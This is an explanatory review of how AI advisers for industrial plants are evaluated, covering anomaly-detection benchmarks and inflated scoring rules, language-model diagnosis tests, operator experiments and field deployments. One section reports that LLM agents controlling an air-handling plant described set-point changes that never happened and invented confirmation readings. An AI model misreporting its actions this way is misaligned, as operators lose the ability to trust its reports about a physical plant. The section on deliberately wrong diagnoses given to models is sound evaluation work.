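Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports a much better result on SWaT. Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, of the University of Bristol, combined two detectors and identified 40 of 41 anomalies. ECOD, a statistical detector, found more anomalies than DeepSVDD, a neural network, but it raised more false alarms and missed some anomalies that DeepSVDD found. The researchers also added methods that show which sensors contributed to an alarm.

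The article describes the anomalies as records and says they make up 5.77% of the 946,722 total, or about 54,600. The 41 anomalies must therefore be episodes averaging about 1,300 records each. The article doesn't report a false alarm rate, which matters because accepting an alarm from either detector increases false alarms as well as detections.

Even if the 41 episodes were a random sample of possible attacks on this plant, 40 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 87% to almost 100%. The recording includes no tests during a hot summer, with a clogged filter or after a pump replacement, so the result doesn't show how the detector would perform in those conditions. The 2017 SWaT paper warned that results from this dataset may not apply to other systems. Drift within SWaT is another reason for caution, since Shi and colleagues found that four other detectors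 classified most of its later normal operation as abnormal.

### How scores get inflated

Randomly splitting recorded readings into training and test sets can make a model look more accurate than it will be on new data. Suppose the reactor's historian stores one set of readings a minute, and an engineer randomly assigns 80% of the minutes to training and 20% to testing. The chance that a test minute has at least one immediate neighbour in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Readings barely change in a minute, so a model that repeats the answer from the nearest training example will look accurate in the test, but it will have no such neighbours for next month's readings. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in the normal data for their closest case study by splitting the data in time order and discarding five windows of readings at each boundary.

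Scoring rules can inflate results far more. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags one moment of an anomaly gets credit for all of it. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule on the grounds that plants need the anomaly to be detected, and the number of flagged moments hardly matters. That is reasonable for an operator, who needs only one alarm, but the rule also raises the scores of detectors that guess.

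SWaT's test recording has about 396,000 normal records and 53,900 anomalous ones. Suppose the anomalous records form 41 equal episodes of about 1,315 each, and a program flags 0.17% of all records at random. The program has an 89% chance (1 − 0.9983¹³¹⁵) of flagging at least one record in a given episode. Under point adjustment, which counts every record in an episode as detected if any one of them is flagged, it would detect about 48,000 anomalous records and raise roughly 670 false alarms, for an F1 score of about 0.94. Without point adjustment, the same flags would have an F1 score of 0.003.

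*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that, under point adjustment, a random detector beat the best real detector in the study on both the SWaT and WADI benchmarks, scoring 0.96 on WADI.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested the scoring rules proposed as replacements. In a single run, a random detector seldom came near the best real detector under any of them. But some rules failed when Lyu kept the best of several random runs. Under one event-based rule, the best of three random runs reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series. Rules in the AUC family took about nine to eleven runs to reach that level. Scores based on precision and recall hardly changed. An owner should therefore ask a supplier how many versions it tried before reporting the best.

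Researchers can also tune a detector on the test data. *Beyond Sharing*, for example, tried every possible alarm threshold, reported the highest F1 score, and also used point adjustment. A plant can't do this because it has to choose its threshold before the faults occur. On HAI, a limit that Shi and colleagues had set to flag 0.5% of normal moments flagged 2.19% of them in the test. With one check a minute, that would mean 32 false alarms a day instead of seven.

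A fair test of the reactor adviser would fix the threshold in advance, then record the number of episodes detected, the delay before the first alarm and the number of false alarms per day.

### Manipulated inputs

Few tests measure how manipulated readings change the advice, but simulators show how far the effects can spread. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a reactor's pressure sensor reads too low. If nobody intervenes, the plant shuts down about three hours later because the liquid level at the bottom of the distillation column is too high. An operator or adviser who started from the final alarm would investigate the column first, although the fault is in the reactor's sensor.

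Language models can also receive a false diagnosis from another tool. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, supplied deliberately wrong diagnoses for data from a commercial semiconductor etching machine. These diagnoses overturned six of 23 answers that had been right. Repeating the questions without the false diagnoses overturned none.

More relevant evidence gave the models some protection against wrong advice. In a test on damaged bearings, Kim showed them the vibration frequencies that each type of damage produces. Among cases the models could already solve, this reduced the share of right answers lost to wrong advice by about 25 percentage points on average. Regrouping the Tennessee Eastman measurements by subsystem, without adding information, had no clear benefit.

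Another defence is to check the proposed action separately. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which, for each action, the model must cite evidence that the plant's rules accept. If the readings are unreliable, "verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers. A model advising on a reactor with a suspect thermometer could pass by asking for a manual reading, even if it could not identify the fault.

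### Language models as plant advisers

Kim's main experiment used seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model diagnosed 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, choosing one of six possible states for each. It did this first on its own, then again when given the answer of a small conventional classifier that Kim had trained on separate runs.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
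|---|---|
| Language model alone (average of seven) | 64.7% |
| Language model given the classifier's answer | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| At least one of the two right | 92.8% |

The classifier's advice made the language models more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the classifier alone. They mostly erred by rejecting its correct advice. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the models were initially wrong, and they still answered wrongly in 140 of these after receiving its advice. In 99 cases the models were initially right and the classifier was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer in 15. Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, so the gap between the models and the classifier alone could differ with another classifier.

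The averages don't show that the two models responded to the classifier in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the classifier's valid corrections but kept only 25% of its own right answers when the classifier was wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 accepted no corrections and kept all of its own right answers. An owner who swapped one for the other would get quite different errors, even though both models come from the same company.

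Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on a real air-handling plant that dries air for a test chamber. In live runs, the agents could change one set-point through a separate safety layer, which refused 25 of their 61 commands. The agents brought the humidity or temperature into its target band in 12 of 14 runs.

The agents' reports were much less reliable than their control of the plant. With the open model GLM-5.2, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run were unsupported by the data it had received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the range was 4% to 19%. In at least four runs, the agents reported set-point changes that had never happened. One agent issued no commands for over three hours but reported five changes in that time, and it invented confirmation readings for four of them. A tester therefore has to check an agent's reports against the plant's log.

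Joo and Kim also replayed a real incident in which a humidity reading held at 0% had triggered a series of shutdowns. Four open models received full marks for naming this trigger when their instructions included the lesson from the incident, but averaged a third of the marks when the lesson was only in a searchable journal. Across this and one other incident, the models used the search tool in four of 24 trials.

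A model can also give different answers to the same question. In another of Joo and Kim's tasks, GLM-5.2 avoided the most tempting mistake in three of five runs of the same question. Kim repeated every question because answers can change even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, it has a 90% chance of passing a single trial. A tester needs 29 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once.

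Checks on proposed actions can compensate for weak models. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios on a simulated reactor and distillation column, and 18 ended in a shutdown when no agent intervened. GPT-5 nano and two small open models reduced this to between five and eight shutdowns when their actions were checked. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 shutdowns when the only check was whether the plant could carry out the command, seven with fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure, and 15 when a second call to the same model reviewed its actions.

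These models are far weaker than current ones, so the comparison between checks is more useful than the totals. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each case only once, so chance could explain the difference between 13 and 15. They also stopped the simulated clock while the agent was deciding, whereas a real reactor would have kept heating up.

An adviser may correctly identify a loss of cooling and then recommend a step that breaks a procedure or comes too late, so ADMITBench scores diagnosis and action separately. Strengths elsewhere cannot make up for an action's failure on evidence, authority, procedure or predicted consequences. Misra and colleagues state that no score is a safety certificate or permission to deploy.

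### Using the results for a particular plant

An owner can learn most from these tests by running two versions of an adviser on the same cases. Shi and colleagues modified a detector and cut its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27.3%. They also measured average precision, which is how well the detector ranks attacks above normal moments. It fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when they refitted the detector's definition of normal operation, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old definition. Someone who looked only at prediction error might have approved an update that made detection worse.

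The same scores cannot provide a failure rate for a particular plant, because that rate depends on which faults occur there. In the diesel test, 92% of diagnoses were correct overall. That figure would fall to about 80% if half the diagnosed faults were constant offsets and half were scaling errors, and to 63% if all were scaling errors.

The small number of cases also limits these tests. To show with 95% confidence that an adviser fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, drawn from the conditions the plant will meet. SWaT has 41 anomalies, and Kim's main test had 150 runs. A simulator could generate thousands more cases, but only with the kinds of fault its programmers included.

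## Experiments with people following AI advice

The model tests in the previous section had no operator who could accept or reject the advice. Researchers in Turin and Dublin have studied that decision in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Medical researchers have gone further by showing people incorrect AI output.

### The formaldehyde plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, compared 23 volunteers who worked without an AI adviser with 25 who had one. Most were master's students in chemical engineering. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and it has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Each volunteer dealt with three faults:

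1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails. The operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand before the pressure drops too far.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section fails, and many alarms go off. Nobody can repair the fault from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague works on site.

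Both groups had an alarm list, a trend graph and written procedures on screen. The second group also saw the adviser's output in a suggestion box. The adviser's main part is a probability model that the researchers built from the plant's physical equations. It flags a fault when readings contradict each other, such as a low nitrogen flow while the automatic controller is on. For each possible action, it then projects the plant's state up to ten minutes ahead, multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, and recommends the action with the best total.

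For the first fault, the result is a nitrogen flow range of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, which learned by trial and error, proposes an exact value of 5.6. If a value from this model falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

### Faster reactions to the simpler faults

Reaction time runs from the start of the fault to the operator's first switch from automatic to manual control. The 2024 paper gives its times without a unit, but a later paper on the same experiment shows they are in seconds. A difference counts as significant here if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

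| Fault | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pressure control | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | Yes |
| 1: pressure control | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | No |
| 2: nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | Yes |
| 2: nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | Yes |
| 3: temperature control | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | No |
| 3: temperature control | Response time | 788 s | 680 s | No |

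For the first fault, the adviser saved almost three minutes on average. This matters because the operator's goal was to keep a low-pressure switch from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm. Reaction times with the adviser had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, which was larger than their average, so some volunteers must have reacted very late.

Part of the gain probably came from an earlier warning. The suggestion box could display a fault before any alarm sounded, while the other group had to notice the change or wait for the alarm. A simple early alarm with no recommended flow might have saved some of the same time. Testing this would have required a third group with only that alarm.

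*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the response time for the third fault as a survival time, meaning how long the operator kept the temperature from spiking in an 18-minute run. If the 2024 paper used the same definition, a longer time is better, and the group with the adviser did slightly worse.

The 2025 paper also reports the full experiment, which had 92 participants in four groups, each with one more aid than the last. Group 1 had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, Group 2 had alarms sorted by priority, Group 3 had procedures on screen, and Group 4 had the adviser as well. The two groups in the 2024 paper match Groups 3 and 4.

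In this analysis of 87 participants, operators with the adviser again reacted to the first two faults and recovered from them faster. For the second fault, they also chose more accurate settings, and the plant ended up in a safer state. For the third, the only significant difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms.

The share of operators who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly between Groups 3 and 4 for any of the faults, but with 21 people in each group, the comparison could detect only a large difference. The papers' "overall performance" rating does not show whether failure rates differed, because for the first two faults it ranks people only by how fast they recovered. An owner who reads that an adviser improved performance should check whether fewer operators failed or they only recovered faster.

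For the third fault, sorting the alarms by priority reduced failures (Group 2 compared with Group 1), but the adviser did not reduce them significantly. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between Groups 1 and 2, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. Even so, an owner whose operators struggle with floods of alarms has some reason to sort the alarms before buying an adviser.

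### Did operators understand the plant less well?

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. The researchers measured it by asking questions while the simulation was running and scoring monitoring, planning and intervention from 1 to 5. After each fault, participants also rated their own awareness on a ten-item questionnaire called SART.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that people with the adviser scored significantly lower on the live questions, both overall and on monitoring and intervention. Their planning scores were also lower, but not significantly. Self-ratings did not differ significantly on any of the ten items. Operators may not notice that they understand less, so testers should not rely on self-ratings alone.

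Overall workload, which participants rated on NASA's Task Load Index, did not differ significantly either. Of the index's six parts, only frustration was significantly lower with the adviser. The abstract still says that the adviser can reduce cognitive workload. The frustration result alone is weak support for this, because if six independent items are tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

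The companion paper *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) concludes, apparently from the same two groups, that the adviser reduced workload and increased awareness. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper's own results and discussion sections both report lower awareness with the adviser, so the conflict is mostly between its conclusion and its data.

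The two papers' results differ partly because of the measures they chose. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1, averaged it over the three faults and plotted the group averages, whereas the other paper tested each difference for significance. Abbas and colleagues could therefore show a lower average workload as a reduction where the other paper would report no significant difference.

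The SART score may have caused further confusion. It has three parts: the demands of the situation, the attention a person can supply, and the person's understanding. The usual formula is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The companion paper defines the awareness score as demand minus supply, so a lower number is better. Suppose an operator's demand is 12, supply 18 and understanding 14. The printed formula gives −6 and the usual one gives 20. If supply rises to 20, the printed score falls to −8 while the usual score rises to 22. A reader could therefore interpret a drop in the plotted score as either a loss or a gain in awareness.

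The paper also reports that, among people who had the adviser, those who followed it more closely scored higher on the live questions. People who understand the plant better may find it easier to carry out a recommendation, so this correlation does not show that the adviser raised awareness.

Another problem is that the live questions differed between groups. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers asked most participants which alarm to check first and why a certain alarm had gone off, but asked the adviser group what the adviser's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Most participants got their questions around minutes 6, 8 and 12, but the adviser group could get the first one as early as minute 2. The published dataset description, *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024),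 confirms that the questioning differed for this group.

Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording of the questions, but probably not all of it, because the third question, about what would change in the plant after the operator's action, was the same for everyone. If the intervention score came from that question, as its name suggests, the adviser group did worse even there. Lower awareness in the adviser group is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how large the loss was.

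A fairer test would ask both groups the same questions at the same time after the fault and check their answers against the simulator. For example, the question "Is the tank pressure rising or falling?" has a right answer whether or not the operator has an adviser. The questions would still need careful timing, since some participants found questions intrusive during a flood of alarms.

Body measurements have added little so far. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, analysed data from 41 participants. Pupils were 5% to 9% smaller with the adviser, which suggests less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Less effort could mean that the adviser has taken over tedious work or that the operator has stopped checking the plant.

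### Good advice cannot reveal overreliance

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness fell because people relied too much on the adviser. Overreliance means following automated advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. The published descriptions of the experiment mention no trials with deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment could not test for overreliance.

The third fault came closest to requiring the operator to notice a mistake and overrule the adviser, but it did not require this. The adviser first recommended controlling the cooling water by hand, which did not solve the problem. That was a reasonable first attempt, however, and the adviser itself then told the operator to call the supervisor.

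Abbas and colleagues had also built the adviser for these three faults. They treated its exact values as ideal and measured how far each operator departed from them. Larger departures were associated with worse outcomes, which suggests that the advice was generally good. The same scoring would fail with an adviser that makes mistakes. If a frozen sensor led the reactor adviser to recommend 40 cubic metres an hour and an alert operator chose the correct 48, the operator's choice would be scored as an error of 8 cubic metres an hour.

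Not everyone who had the adviser followed it. The *Lessons Learnt* paper reports that many in that group preferred the written procedures, while some used the adviser only when short of time. Others did not notice its suggestions at first, or skipped crucial steps in them. People who tried to follow the adviser and the procedures together sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the adviser. The measured times therefore show the effect of having an adviser available, which may be smaller or larger than the effect of following it.

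Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier nuclear power experiment with a similar result. Thirty-two graduate students used a system that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, and their errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Mietkiewicz's group points out that the study did not measure situation awareness. This result supports using a system that is working properly, but an owner also needs to know what operators do when it isn't.

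### Planting wrong advice

Testers have to plant wrong advice when testing operators, because an adviser won't make enough comparable mistakes by itself. If an adviser is wrong 5% of the time and 25 people each work through three faults, the experiment will contain about four wrong recommendations, probably on different faults.

For the reactor adviser, a tester could prepare three versions of a situation in which the vessel needs 48 cubic metres of cooling water an hour. In the first the adviser gives no recommendation, in the second it recommends 48, and in the third it recommends 40. The third version should also contain evidence of the mistake, such as a rising reactor temperature and a feed-temperature reading that has not moved for forty minutes. Without such evidence, an operator would have no reason to doubt the advice, and following it would not be overreliance.

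The version without advice is necessary because people also make mistakes on their own. Here is an invented set of results:

| Advice on the screen | Operators who choose an acceptable flow |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Right (48) | 95% |
| Wrong (40) | 40% |

Right advice adds 15 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 40. A test with only right advice would have reported the gain and missed the loss. If the adviser is right with probability p, operators who use it choose an acceptable flow in this share of cases:

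0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

The share of acceptable flows equals the unaided 80% when the adviser is right about 73% of the time. An adviser that is right less often lowers the share in this control room, and one that is right 93% of the time raises it to 91%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrong advice leads to an overheated vessel while right advice only saves water, the adviser has to be right far more often than 73% of the time to be worth having.

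Planted errors have to be fairly rare, because operators who see wrong advice in every second case will soon distrust all of it and stop behaving like a crew whose adviser is usually right. But rare errors make tests long. The formaldehyde runs took 15 to 18 minutes each, so showing a participant one wrong recommendation in 20 would take five to six hours. Shorter cases help, as does spreading the errors over more people, with each person's wrong case at a random position. The first wrong case is the most informative, since anyone who catches it will be more suspicious afterwards.

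Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 10 of 25 operators follow the wrong advice, the true rate could be from about 21% to 61%. That is enough to show a problem exists, but comparing two displays would usually require more people.

The tester should also include cases where the AI fails to give a warning it should have given. For example, an AI maintenance adviser may fail to flag a worn pump, and operators who have come to depend on it may stop looking for wear themselves. Such errors are easy to leave out of a test because nothing appears on the screen.

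### Experiments in medicine

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The test comes from medicine, so its figures do not apply directly to control rooms. The details below are from Ohio State University's own account of the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

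Each participant reviewed ten remotely monitored patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that each patient would need emergency care. The screen always showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, it also showed an AI prediction as a percentage, AI notes that pointed out relevant data, both, or neither.

More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by over 100%, which is possible only on a scale that can go below zero. For example, suppose people rate their concern at 7 on average for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. If misleading predictions change these ratings to 4 and 5, people are more concerned about the stable patients and the gap becomes −1, a fall of 133%.

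Neither the nurses nor the AI did better in every case. Morey and colleagues conclude that safety-critical organisations should test people and AI together, using cases with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Their study supports Bye's argument for joint testing in nuclear control rooms and adds measurements of what happens when the AI fails.

Each nurse in this study saw a fixed set of data and gave one answer. A reactor operator can watch the temperature after changing the flow and correct a poor decision, so wrong advice might do less harm in a plant. But operators often have to deal with several alarms at once. Only a test on a plant simulator can show which of these differences matters more.

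*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, covers further experiments. In one on automation bias in mammography, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer. Sánchez also reports that wrong advice misled physicians even when they had training in AI literacy. Sánchez considers these findings preliminary because they come from single studies or from designs with clear limits.

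The same review describes much larger trials in which AI helped. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced their reading workload by 44%. This is compatible with the harm in the smaller experiments because, as in the reactor calculation above, an AI that is usually right can improve the overall result even if it misleads doctors when it is wrong.

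People may also underuse good advice. In a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. Some language models in the previous section made a similar mistake when they rejected a classifier's correct diagnoses. A tester therefore has to count how often operators reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

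### Explanations and displayed confidence

In the nursing experiment, showing the reasons behind a recommendation did little to reduce overreliance. Participants tended to follow the AI's prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, even when its notes pointed to data that did not support the prediction. Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the bar "swept everything else away". Participants might have paid more attention to the notes if the bar had been less prominent, so the result applies to this design and not to every explanation.

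The prediction was a percentage, so displaying a probability does not automatically make people cautious. But the experiment did not compare the same prediction with and without a number, so it cannot show what effect the number had.

Abbas and colleagues found only correlations in the formaldehyde experiment. People who considered the adviser easier to understand scored higher on the live awareness questions. Clear explanations may have helped them to understand the plant, or people who already understood the plant may have found the explanations clearer. People who valued the adviser's exact settings also tended to trust it more, which is an improvement only if the advice is reliable.

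To test a confidence display, the researcher would give two groups of operators the same cases and the same advice, but show only one group the confidence figure. The researcher has to score decisions on right advice separately from decisions on wrong advice. The invented results below are for an adviser that is right 90% of the time. A decision counts as correct if the operator accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

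| Display | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 95% | 60% | 89.5% |
| Advice with confidence figure | 93% | 30% | 90.7% |
| Advice with the same general warning every time | 75% | 40% | 73.5% |

Showing the confidence figure halves the acceptance of wrong advice but raises the share of correct decisions by only about one percentage point, because wrong advice is uncommon. A tester who reported only the share of correct decisions might dismiss a valuable display. The general warning also reduces the acceptance of wrong advice, but by making operators sceptical of all advice.

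The test also needs cases in which the AI gives wrong advice with high confidence. If the displayed confidence drops to 55% whenever the advice is bad, operators can identify bad advice just by reading the number. But with a frozen transmitter, the confidence may stay at 93%, and operators could then be more likely to accept a mistake than if they had seen no number. The nuclear display by Cho and Lee, described earlier, could be tested this way by comparing a version that shows the confidence of the two leading diagnoses with one that hides it.

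### What student volunteers can show

Both main experiments relied largely on students. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had no real experience as control room operators. The volunteers trained for about an hour, then spent about an hour dealing with the three faults.

Students are useful for finding faults in a display. In the formaldehyde plant, one participant shut down the plant by accident because the emergency button and the button for closing a window were both blue. An experienced operator might make that mistake less often, but changing the colour doesn't need to be justified by a trial with licensed staff. Students are also available in large numbers, so researchers can compare several versions of a display before asking operators to test the best one.

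Experiments with students are a poor basis for estimating how often a plant's own crew would follow bad advice, and the error could go in either direction. An operator with ten years at the reactor may see at once that a flow of 40 cubic metres an hour is too low for the current load. But an operator who has followed good advice every day for a year may check it less carefully than a student who first used the adviser an hour ago. Sánchez's review also includes a warning about long-term use, from a study in which the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed.

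The owner therefore needs test results from licensed operators, preferably with a repeat test after some months of use. Testing a handful of operators can reveal a serious problem but cannot rule one out. If 12 operators, the number of licensed nurses in the Ohio State study, each received one piece of wrong advice and all rejected it, the true rate of acceptance could still be as high as 22%.

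## What plants and surveys report from use

Several companies have described AI advisers and controllers used in working plants, some of them for years. These accounts come mostly from companies that sell or use the software, and they report benefits far more often than errors.

| Site | Task | Mode | Time in use | Who reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | Answer questions about a process controller | Advisory | Trial, length not published | A Dow engineer |
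| Albemarle, five continents | Predict production, equipment and quality problems | Advisory | Routine use, length not published | An Albemarle manager |
| Google data centres | Cut energy use for cooling | Advisory from 2016, direct control by 2018 | Still running in 2022 | Google and DeepMind |
| ENEOS Materials, Japan | Adjust two valves on a distillation column | Advisory for six months, then direct control | Over four years | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
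| TotalEnergies, Texas | Warn of falling steam pressure and other events | Advisory | Pilot, from October 2024 | TotalEnergies and Honeywell |

The two direct controllers work within fixed limits. Thermos would therefore call them supervisory, although their makers call them autonomous.

### Dow and Albemarle

AspenTech sells software for advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the plant to adjust several set-points at once. Its AI adviser, AVA, answers questions about what the APC is doing. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes a demonstration in which a crude-oil unit runs below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another, and ranks the options by how close they come to the target. AspenTech's chief AI technologist, Heiko Claussen, says a language model on its own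 would invent an explanation, so AVA bases its answers on simulations.

Dow tried AVA on a couple of APC applications, with mixed results. According to Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, the company's experts asked it questions and felt it added little to their existing monitoring tools. Dow has not given it to operators or less experienced support staff, because the cost is "fairly prohibitive" for the value. Ashcraft did not say how many of AVA's answers were wrong, so the trial does not show whether its advice was reliable.

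Ashcraft also said that AI advisers in general often cannot explain their conclusions, and that operators are obliged to turn off anything they cannot explain. AspenTech's simulations only partly solve this problem, because they can show that a change would raise production without showing why production fell. The cause might be a restricted heat exchanger, a plugged instrument or different feed, and the same change could have different effects downstream in each case.

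Ashcraft expects newer staff to gain the most from such tools, because veterans can often reach the same conclusions faster. But newer staff are also less likely to recognise bad advice, and Dow's trial used experts, so it could not show how often newer staff would follow such advice.

Albemarle, a specialty chemicals company, runs thousands of models that use principal component analysis to find unusual combinations of readings. Jonathan Alexander, who manages its manufacturing AI and analytics, told Chemical Processing that AI and analytics save more than $150 million a year. He also reported improvements of 5% to 20% in production and overall equipment effectiveness. The article does not explain how Albemarle calculated the savings or how many of the models' warnings were false.

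The savings cover all of Albemarle's AI and analytics, so they cannot be credited to any one adviser. Alexander says suppliers have relabelled existing products as AI because AI projects attract more funding. A company's "AI savings" can therefore depend partly on what it counts as AI. Still, the models check for drifting instruments, sticking valves and scale in pipes, the kinds of fault that would mislead the reactor adviser.

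### Two operators with the same kind of automation

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer, told the magazine about two operators who faced equipment failures on the same type of unit. When a cooling fan belt broke, one operator knew the APC would cut the feed as the temperature rose, and adjusted its model by hand to hold the feed steady during the repair. The unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator had a feed cut and could say only that the APC had done it.

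Strobhar also quoted an operator as saying that APC "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". These are recollections about conventional automation, so they cannot show how common either response is. But they suggest a problem with counting overrides. A plant's log would record an intervention by the first operator and none by the second, although the first understood the process better.

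### Google's data centres

Google's first AI system for data centre cooling only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out themselves. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The operators learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment, but found that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, give this workload as the reason for moving to direct control, but don't say how often the recommendations had been right.

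Every five minutes, the direct controller reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits the operators have set. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action again. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to conventional rules at any time.

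Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. They compared the system with the sites' earlier performance, so changes in weather or equipment may have contributed. For example, if mild weather cut energy use by 10% and the AI cut the remainder by 20%, energy use would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the old level. The 28% saving measured by a before-and-after comparison would then include the effect of the weather.

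In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison at two commercial facilities. They alternated daily between an AI controller and a conventional one from the building-controls company Trane, so that both ran in similar weather. The AI controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These savings are lower than those reported earlier for Google's data centres, but they do not refute them because the facilities were different.

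Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the AI's actions, such as the range of a set-point, but not on results such as a water temperature, because those depended on the model's predictions. The building's own system could change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment. The researchers also refitted the model every day on all the data collected so far, which risked making a sensor fault look normal.

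*Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (The Star, July 2022) reported that DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting cooling in Google's data centres and that former staff had founded Phaidra to serve heavy industry. Phaidra's *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* shows that the company now works with data centres too. In September 2026, Phaidra announced a product that provides AI insights to operators at Aligned Data Centers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the Trane experiments as two field tests, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

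The industry still cites Google's 2016 result. Uptime Institute cautions that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site can achieve.

### The ENEOS distillation column

At ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant, a column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not controlled these valves well.

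Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, describes how the companies introduced the AI:

1. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, and the AI learned on it by trial and error.
2. Engineers reviewed its actions. If they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they went back to training.
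3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in those they accepted.
4. The AI then controlled the valves directly within fixed limits. The existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could switch it off.

The first long run of direct control lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have made about 3,360 adjustments. Conditions change little in 15 minutes and the run covered only part of one winter, so it does not amount to 3,360 independent tests.

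Operators sometimes had doubts about the AI, even though they never took over from it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A record of the time, readings and outcome for each call would have shown whether their concerns were justified.

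A revised model began operating in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. In its first year it coped with feed that varied from day to day and with a temperature swing of roughly 40 °C between the seasons. Yokogawa (2023) announced ENEOS's formal adoption of the system in March 2023. In September 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that the system had run for more than four years without model-related problems and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

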